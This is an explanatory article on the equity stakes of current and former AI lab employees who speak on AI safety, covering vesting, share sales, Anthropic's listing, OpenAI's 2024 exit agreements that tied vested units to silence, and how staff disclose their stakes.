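# Equity held by current and former AI lab employees who comment on AI safety

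## What do AI lab employees own, and what does its value depend on?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, pay many of their employees partly in shares or rights to shares. These labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some of their employees also judge how dangerous the systems are. They test models before release, publish research on AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control), sign open letters and testify to legislators. A few resign and explain why in public. Anyone relying on such a statement has reason to ask whether the person making it owns part of the company.

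*Equity* is a share in a company's value that an employee holds as stock, options or some other unit. A person's *stake* is all the equity they hold in a lab. A stake can create a *conflict of interest*, a situation in which a personal interest could distort a judgement that others rely on. An engineer who owns $5 million of a lab's stock and declares its new model safe to release has a conflict of interest even if she is right and never thought about the money. Anthropic took account of this problem at board level. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who elect a majority of the directors. Most of the people who build and test the models, however, own equity.

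### The units

Anthropic's longer-serving staff hold much of their equity as stock options. An option is a right to buy a share later at an exercise price fixed on the day of the grant, and it is worth the difference between that price and the current share price. Anthropic disclosed an average exercise price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, so the average option was then worth about $80 before tax. The share price would have to fall by more than 96 per cent from $83 before that option became worthless.

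Anthropic also grants restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. The employee pays no exercise price. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most of these units required both four years of service and a public listing. Employees who had completed the service still received no shares from those units until the listing, so a large part of their past pay depended on it. Anthropic's staff also receive Class E stock, which carries votes on a few matters but no claim on the company's value.

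OpenAI began as a non-profit, and for years its commercial arm paid staff in a more unusual instrument, the profit participation unit (PPU). A PPU was a contractual claim on a portion of future profits, with no share certificate or vote. When OpenAI reorganised the commercial arm as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, conventional stock replaced the PPUs.

Google and Meta are public companies, so the stock units their researchers receive turn into listed shares. The researchers can sell these shares on any trading day outside the blackout periods that companies impose around financial results.

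### Vesting and the cliff

Equity granted by labs *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, gradually, usually over four years. A *cliff* is the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* explains that technology start-ups have for decades set the cliff at one year, after which the first quarter of the grant vests at once.

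Competition for researchers has led some AI labs to shorten or drop their vesting cliffs. OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed insiders. xAI had made a similar change that summer. OpenAI wanted new hires to take risks without fearing that they would lose their equity if dismissed early, according to a summary of the same report, Particle.news' *OpenAI Scraps Vesting Cliff for New Hires to Retain AI Talent*. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a safety-minded researcher who resigned after four months with nothing vested (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). The OpenAI and Anthropic terms come from insiders' accounts, not published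 policies, so individual contracts may differ.

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher 12,000 shares worth $100 each, or $1.2 million in total. The grant vests quarterly over four years, with a six-month cliff. Each instalment is 750 shares, worth $75,000 at the starting price, and the first two vest together at six months.

| Researcher leaves after | Shares kept | Value at the original price | Value if the price triples | Value if the price halves |
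|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 months | 1,500 | $150,000 | $450,000 | $75,000 |
| 18 months | 4,500 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 | $225,000 |
| 4 years | 12,000 | $1,200,000 | $3,600,000 | $600,000 |

Without the cliff, the researcher who leaves after four months would keep one instalment, worth $75,000. The researcher who leaves after 18 months keeps shares worth $450,000 at the grant price and forfeits the other 7,500. If the price has tripled by then, the forfeited shares are worth $2.25 million and the ones kept are worth $1.35 million. An employee who is thinking of resigning in protest, or who fears dismissal for speaking out, has to consider the loss of those unvested shares. Long-serving employees usually still have some, because companies tend to make new grants while the old ones are vesting.

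Assuming that shares will triple in value is ordinary by this industry's recent standards. Anthropic's current and former employees could sell shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each. Seven months later, the public paid $83 a share, 3.2 times as much.

### Turning equity into cash

Shares in a private company can't be sold on an exchange. The holder needs the company's consent to sell, and Anthropic did not allow direct transfers at all before its listing, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for private-company shares. Holders usually sell through a *tender offer*, an organised sale to approved buyers.

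OpenAI has held several employee share sales. Staff sold $1.5 billion of equity in November 2024, at a company valuation of $157 billion, and $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026 they sold about $7 billion more at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in the 2024 and 2025 sales. In the August 2026 sale, which was open to former employees, OpenAI bought the shares back with its own money. Former employees who wanted to sell then depended on the company both to hold the sale and to pay for the shares.

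OpenAI had not listed its shares by the start of December 2026. It filed confidentially for a listing in June and plans to go public in 2027, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

Anthropic went public first. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. That valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it counts every option and unit as if it were already a share.

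When a company lists, insiders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for a fixed period, so that they do not sell large numbers of shares in the first days. Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages. Eligible employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their covered holdings from the first trading day, and may sell a further 35 per cent once the company publishes its 2026 results early in the new year. These terms also cover former employees and consultants. The seven co-founders must generally wait until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, or until 365 days from the prospectus if that comes sooner, but they may sell up to 29 per cent of their holdings from the spring, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

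After those two windows, most Anthropic employees may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a restriction that other companies usually reserve for senior executives. Under these plans, named after a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the seller commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. The SEC requires at least 30 days between the plan and the first sale, and Mint reported that Anthropic has doubled this to 60 days for many employees. The restriction is meant to prevent insider trading and to let executives share sensitive information with staff. It also means that a researcher who finds something alarming in a new model cannot respond by selling immediately, and remains exposed to any effect of the discovery on the share price. The audience therefore has less reason to suspect that a researcher sold their shares just before issuing a warning.

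### How large the stakes are

An informal 2024 estimate put equity at about two thirds of a mid-level researcher's yearly pay at a large lab. Valuations have risen since then, making older grants worth many times their original value, so employees who joined a few years ago may hold equity worth far more than their salary.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees together held about $232 billion of equity when the company listed, according to reports collected in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is about 15 per cent of the company at its listing valuation, and a mean of nearly $44 million per employee. The lock-up schedule allows a rough check. Non-founder directors and officers, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day. If that is a tenth of what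 they hold, they hold about 3.2 billion shares, worth $262 billion at $83 each. The two totals cover different groups of people but are of the same order of magnitude.

The mean is a poor guide to what any one person holds. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four fifths of its September 2026 workforce had joined in the previous 21 months. They received their grants at higher prices than the early staff did, and on a four-year quarterly schedule they could have vested at most seven sixteenths of their first grant. IBTimes UK reported from the company's filing that outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, net of exercise prices, and that $50.1 billion of this was vested. Both figures depend on an estimate of the share price before the listing. Anthropic did not publish enough about individual holdings to show how many of its staff hold $100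 million or $1 million. Its co-founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy, but the pledges are revocable.

Comparable totals for OpenAI are scarcer because private companies do not have to publish them. Particle.news put OpenAI's projected spending on stock pay for 2025 at about $6 billion. Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion for the same year and another $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's figures understate what it was granting because they leave out the RSUs, whose cost it could not record until it went public.

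Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion in June 2026, before OpenAI's August sale. Many employees chose not to sell. Investors had lined up as much as $6 billion for Anthropic's April tender offer, but employees sold only $4.66 billion of shares. Some buyers could invest only a fraction of the money they had set aside, according to SightsIn Plus, a business news site, which read this as optimism about the company. Employees could also have held on to shares because they expected a listing or a lower tax bill later. Whatever their reasons, lab employees have chosen to keep some of their financial exposure to their companies.

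### What moves the value, and what happens on departure

Unlike a salary, vested equity rises or falls in value with the company, and employees keep it when they leave. The 18-month leaver in the example above holds $1.35 million of stock after the price triples. A further 10 per cent move in the price would change the value of that stock by $135,000, and by then its owner may be working for a university, a regulator or a campaign group. Former employees have no unvested grant to lose and no manager to please, so their remaining interest depends on the share price and on the right to sell. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to cancel leavers' vested units, so even vested equity there was less secure than it looked.

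The share price reflects investors' estimates of future profits, which depend partly on how well new models do. NTV, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November 2026 was about 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter. The Journal attributed the slowdown largely to weak interest in the newest model, GPT-6.2. At the time, OpenAI had found $11 billion of the $20 billion it was trying to raise at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Safety staff advise on decisions to release, delay or restrict models, and these decisions also affect investors' estimates, as does the general mood of the market. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 the next. An employee with 10,000 shares lost $232,000 on paper in that time and could have sold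 at most 1,000 of them.

The personal wealth of Google and Meta staff depends less on AI, because advertising still brings in most of both companies' revenue and employees can sell each batch of shares soon after it vests and put the money elsewhere. But according to NDTV Profit, Alphabet, Google's parent company, was set to become Anthropic's largest shareholder at the listing, so every Google employee with stock has a small indirect interest in a competitor.

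Researchers also move between labs and keep their vested equity. Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and he still held OpenAI equity when he resigned. Someone in that position can truthfully say that the company they are criticising owes them nothing, while still owning part of its closest rival.

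## How did OpenAI tie vested equity to silence, and what changed?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told employees who resigned that they could keep their vested units only if they signed a release. The release contained a *non-disparagement clause*, which forbids criticism of the company, and a promise to keep the agreement secret. Few outsiders knew this before 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described the documents in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). That week, the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, at first announced it in two words. Piper's article offered an explanation for why people who left OpenAI said so little about it.

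OpenAI used a non-disparagement clause before it tied the clause to equity. One former employee, who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a non-profit and gave its staff no equity. His exit agreement forbade disparagement but did not threaten equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in May 2024 that the equity provision dated from 2019.

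### What a leaver had to sign

Employees held their units through two Aestas holding companies that OpenAI managed. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they did not sign, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones, effective the day they left, and they would have to return any payments received on the units since then.

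Someone who signs a general release normally gives up the right to sue over past events. But the Aestas agreement required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI add other terms. The papers OpenAI (2024) prepared for one departing employee show what it added. Suppose a researcher leaves on 1 March 2024 with vested units worth $1 million and receives the same papers on her last day.

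1. A covering letter gives her 60 days, until 30 April, to sign a release if she wants to keep her units.
2. The release that comes with it lapses after seven days, on 8 March. After that she has nothing to sign unless OpenAI sends another copy.
3. In return for her signature she keeps the units she has already earned. OpenAI offers her nothing else.
4. She agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its staff or its investors in a manner calculated to harm its reputation. This promise has no end date.
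5. She agrees to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". She may tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she is liable if any of them passes the information on.
6. If she breaks these promises, OpenAI can claim damages with no stated limit and recover the units and its legal costs. The dispute goes to private arbitration in San Francisco.

She could therefore lose her units by refusing to sign or, if she signed, by later criticising the company.

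In a second report on 22 May 2024, Vox published these documents and described how OpenAI used the deadlines. One departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

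A third leaver refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed the threat, warning him in later papers that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. The Aestas agreement supported this threat too, because it let OpenAI's managing entity choose which unitholders could take part in a tender offer and barred anyone from transferring units without the company's consent. A leaver shut out of every sale would still own the units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had not cancelled them.

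The agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee's vested units at any time for cash at "fair market value". OpenAI could remove a member for "cause", or because it judged in good faith that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, and then cancel all of that person's units. The wording is narrower than the power over any dismissed employee that Vox described, although a company could fit many dismissals under "materially adverse".

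### How secrecy hid the conflict of interest

Suppose the researcher in the example goes on to test OpenAI's models for an independent group. She can tell her readers that she owns OpenAI equity, and they will probably infer that she gains if the company prospers. She cannot tell them that she may lose it if she disparages the company, because the terms of the agreement are secret. Her readers would therefore learn of a milder conflict of interest than the one she has. If she published no criticism, they might conclude that she had found no problems.

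*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* drew attention to this problem. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and noted that some former staff now worked on safety evaluations or AI policy, including in senior posts at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. Its list of possible signatories was a guess. Several people on it replied that they had never signed, and their names were removed.

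Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the contract and still had a financial interest in the company, thought the post exaggerated the contract's effect. He argued that people in policy and evaluation jobs already have reasons not to attack individual companies, that several of the jobs required them to give up lab equity anyway, and that enforcing such a contract would have looked terrible for OpenAI. Other commenters replied that outsiders couldn't check whether the clause had influenced someone, since a person obeying it looks the same as a person with no complaints. Hilton may be right that it changed the behaviour of few people in these jobs, but outsiders still couldn't identify them.

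Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had signed the release. She wrote that she had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. More recent legal advice had persuaded her that the agreement as a whole was probably unenforceable. She ranked ordinary confidentiality agreements first among the things that keep researchers from criticising labs. They already covered whatever an employee had learned inside, so the non-disparagement clause made a difference only to criticism based on public information. She also mentioned that labs could use informal power against critics, for example by collaborating with them less readily or making life harder for their colleagues.

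Barnes is one of hundreds of signatories, and by then she had sold her equity, so OpenAI could no longer threaten to take it away. Her account still suggests that removing the non-disparagement clause would do less to free former staff to speak than the public reaction implied.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than people. He explained on LessWrong that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

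He expected to lose his vested units by refusing. He found them hard to value but thought they made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The New York Times put their value at roughly $1.7 million in June 2024, and TIME later put it at about $2 million. Both figures are estimates because units in a private company have no market price.

Piper described the units as surrendered in her first report. After OpenAI changed its policy, Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reported that it was still unclear whether someone who had refused to sign would get his equity back. Kokotajlo confirmed before the end of May that he had kept his equity, according to Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

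Kokotajlo's case fits OpenAI's claim that it has never cancelled a former employee's vested units. The claim may be true, but it is weak evidence about the threat, because Vox found that most departing employees gave in and signed, which left OpenAI few people whose units it could have cancelled. Kokotajlo also made his choice before OpenAI had promised anything, so the loss he expected is better evidence of his sincerity than what he ended up losing.

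### What the executives signed

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it and would let people keep their units whether or not they signed. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In an internal message, Kwon wrote that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had stayed in place.

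Several executives had signed the documents that Vox published four days later. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the letter that made keeping vested units conditional on a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Altman signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, once for the managing entity and twice on behalf of the members, as their attorney-in-fact.

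Altman had therefore signed a contract that included the power to cancel vested units, which makes his statement hard to accept as it stands. However, he may not have read every clause of the long contract, and its section on releases does not mention criticism of the company. The promise not to disparage OpenAI was in the release that Lightcap signed, so Altman could have known that departing employees had to sign something without knowing what it contained.

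Lightcap cannot use that defence, because his document combined the promise of silence with the right to keep the units. Kwon's letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress and said the company was working to fix the problem, but did not answer the question.

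### Whom did the release reach?

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also said that it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing past signatories, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

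Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms. Piper, replying under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, believed that the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably the people who had left to lead Anthropic. The release may therefore have left out some of the best-known former employees, whose opinions of OpenAI are among the most influential.

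By the start of June, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them, partly because of the secrecy clause. One former employee received an email that freed him only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and he realised that he still could not reveal that the agreement had existed. He asked the human resources department for permission before speaking. OpenAI told other former employees that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Barnes pointed out that the original contract required a document signed by both sides for any change, which left the legal force of an email uncertain.

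The post proposed a way around the silence, based on a practice of some internet companies. These companies state on their websites that they have never received a secret government demand for user data, and remove the statement if they do. The post invited former OpenAI staff who were free of the agreement to state this, so that the silence of the others would be more noticeable.

Piper thought the release had been broad. About half a dozen people she had interviewed before the change later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. Except for people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email releasing them. People who had left earlier did not reliably get one, but those she knew of were released when they asked. Her sources were people willing to talk to a reporter, so she could have missed some. But OpenAI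 did not choose them, and their accounts are better evidence than the low number of public announcements, which the secrecy clause would have kept down anyway.

OpenAI gave a less complete answer about tender offers. When Vox asked whether it would exclude critics from future sales, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That addressed people who had joined competitors, but Vox had asked about people who would not sign. Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company had voided both the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, but he did not mention its control over who could sell. OpenAI did open its August 2026 sale to former employees, though that does not show whether it excluded any individuals.

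### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, and to stop retaliating against critics by interfering with their vested financial benefits. The second demand would also cover excluding critics from a tender offer, which OpenAI's promises had not ruled out.

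They also asked for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and for a culture of open criticism. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Labs have legitimate secrets, including details that could help someone misuse a model, and an employee deciding alone what to publish could misjudge what should stay secret.

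In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal regulators. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

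The 2024 release supports part of this complaint. OpenAI allowed signatories to give information to any state or federal agency and to take part in investigations, but made them waive any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, and it has treated waivers of those awards as illegal. In 2016 it fined BlueLinx, a building-products distributor, over severance agreements that let departing employees talk to the SEC but made them give up any award.

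OpenAI could argue that its waiver does not cover SEC awards, because elsewhere in the release the employee gives up only money from OpenAI itself, and the SEC pays awards from its own fund. OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The allegation about prior consent concerned the company's agreements more generally, and the agency exception in the 2024 release does not support it.

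### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had non-disparagement agreements too. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on LessWrong to a user's claim that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to sign one and keep it secret. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely included such clauses in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had been removing them from its standard documents since 1 June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

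A severance agreement normally offers departing employees extra money, which they can refuse without losing anything they already own, so it puts less pressure on them than OpenAI did. The effect on the audience was similar, though, where people believed they had to keep the agreement secret, and McCandlish conceded that some of the earlier contracts had been unclear on this point. He was describing the practice of his own company, Anthropic, which did not publish the contracts.

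In October 2024, Anthropic wrote a version of the promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under that version, a non-disparagement clause may not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Anthropic can amend the policy on its own, so it protects former employees less than a signed release would.

### Exit terms and the law in 2026

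OpenAI's more recent disputes with departing employees have been about confidentiality. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who soon criticised the company publicly, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three called this a pretext for punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company had complained in his exit call that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

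OpenAI seems to have loosened its control over plain criticism. The three dismissed researchers spoke within days, whereas employees who left in 2023 had stayed silent for years. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had also written on X, while still employed, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, it weakens that evidence because, as the three themselves warned, colleagues who see a critic lose his job may become more careful.

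Several laws now limit what a lab can write into its contracts:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most capable models to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
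- California's Silenced No More Act of 2021 prevents exit agreements from barring people from discussing unlawful acts at work. It also gives them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would have left about that long.
- Federal law requires employers to give workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider waiving age-discrimination claims, and to offer them something they are not already owed. OpenAI's 2024 release included such a waiver, allowed seven days and offered only vested units.
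- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and they cannot sign that protection away. A lab's staff come within it once the lab lists its shares.

None of these laws gives general protection to someone who publishes an essay about AI risk. SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who took a concern to one would have to rely on the lab's own rules. Former employees are in an even weaker position, because the section protects a developer's employees.

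OpenAI no longer uses the units at the centre of the 2024 dispute and switched to standard restricted stock units in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). The 2023 agreement allowed OpenAI to cancel a member's vested units for "cause", which a company might claim after dismissing someone for mishandling information. OpenAI's listing papers are still confidential, so the public cannot yet check whether they give the company a similar power over the new shares.

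## What do current lab employees say about their stakes when they speak on safety?

OpenAI's exit papers bound people who were leaving. Current employees also comment on safety, and their readers nearly always learn where they work, but less often whether they own part of the company. *Disclosure* means telling the audience about a stake at the time of the comment, so naming an employer is only partial disclosure.

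In 2023 Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google published *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* in Nature, which described a medical question-answering model and reported how often clinicians thought its answers could cause harm. In the competing-interests statement, Singhal and his Google colleagues wrote that they were employees of Alphabet and might own stock as part of their standard pay. By July 2026 Singhal worked at OpenAI, and he signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. His entry on the letter reads "AGI Benefits / Health AI, OpenAI" and does not mention stock.

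The difference in what he disclosed reflects each venue's requirements, not a change in his candor. Nature requires authors to declare shares in any company that could gain or lose from a publication, while the letter's list has space only for a name, job and employer. Even the Nature wording, "may own stock", doesn't specify who owns stock or how much.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The letter Singhal signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

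A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 within two days. By one estimate, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. These percentages are approximate because the headcounts came from LinkedIn.

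Neither the statement nor any of the 70 public comments mentions the signers' equity, though some signers revealed other things about their position. Nicholas Joseph wrote that he leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. Stephanie Chan of Google signed "in a personal capacity", and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added that he did not speak for the company. Swante Scholz worried that his employer, Google, was making a catastrophe more likely by adding to the race. Several signers blamed commercial pressure on the companies, but none connected it with their own pay.

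The 71 comments that don't mention a stake are not evidence of concealment. Most of the comments are a few sentences long, and the press had reported on lab pay for years. Some signers had also discussed their stakes elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who has written about accepting its equity, used his comment only to link to an essay on restraining AI development.

Readers could reasonably assume that most signers from Anthropic and OpenAI owned some equity in their employer, but the employer's name can be a poor guide to what a particular signer owned.

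| Entry on the list | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, CEO, Anthropic | He owns a co-founder's stake and has made a revocable pledge to give most of it away |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | He had no vested Anthropic equity, but he owned equity in OpenAI |
| John Schulman, Chief Scientist, Thinking Machines | He co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic, and may or may not have kept equity in either |
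| An interpretability researcher, EleutherAI | EleutherAI is a non-profit and has no shares to give its staff |

Coxon's entry is the most misleading of the four, though not through any fault of his, because anyone who discounted his signature over his Anthropic stake would have had the wrong company in mind.

Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic publicly endorsed the letter and pointed out that its chief executive had signed. Staff at those two companies therefore took little risk of displeasing their managers by signing, so their signatures are weaker evidence of independence than they would have been on a letter the companies opposed.

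### Altman's answer to the Senate

Altman made the best-known statement about equity by the head of a lab on 16 May 2023, when he testified on AI regulation before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he earned enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

This was accurate for shares or units in Altman's own name, but he did have an indirect interest, which OpenAI described on its website later that year. He used to run the start-up investor Y Combinator and had a share in one of its funds, which made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full time. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he called this interest a tiny sliver. He also said that he had once held some OpenAI equity through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia, and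 that this had been easier to sell.

Neither he nor OpenAI gave a value for the two holdings. If they were as small as he suggested, they would hardly have changed the senators' view of his testimony. But he could have mentioned them in one sentence, and the senators might reasonably have taken "no equity" to include them.

Kennedy's question did not cover other financial interests. Altman was a large shareholder in Reddit when it agreed in May 2024 to supply content to OpenAI, so he could gain from OpenAI's business without owning any of it. Later that year, OpenAI's board discussed giving him a stake. Someone who expects to receive equity also has an interest in its value, even if he can truthfully say he owns none.

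OpenAI gave him no shares when it reorganised in October 2025. US rules require a company going public to disclose the holdings of its directors and best-paid executives, so any later grant should appear in OpenAI's listing papers once it publishes them.

### Essays by people with a large stake

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. He previously helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024, he disclosed the marriage and said that through his wife he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

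The essay proposed that labs commit in advance to specific safeguards once their models reach specific abilities. Anthropic already had a policy of that kind, so his family owned part of a company that could benefit if the idea spread. A reader who knew only his job title would have taken him for a philanthropist with no commercial interest. He named both companies and explained his connection to them, but left out the size of the stake.

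Karnofsky had been making similar disclosures for years. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI, and that he shared a house with Dario and another OpenAI researcher. There was no equity to disclose because OpenAI was still purely a non-profit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the money at stake in AI is a "trap" because it makes restraint so difficult. Quartz noted that this came from the head of a leading lab and read the essay partly as a positioning statement for his company. The essay also covers threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons and the concentration of power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found Amodei's proposed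 remedies more valuable than his warnings.

In the essay's passage on economic inequality, Amodei cited the co-founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth and added that staff had pledged shares worth billions. He presented this as an example of what rich people owe society. The passage shows that he expects to be very rich, but he does not warn there that his stake could affect his policy advice.

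Some of that advice would have commercial effects. For example, he argued for keeping advanced chips from China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and so benefit its shareholders. He is one of the largest individual shareholders, though he may well be right about the danger and could have reached the same view without owning any shares.

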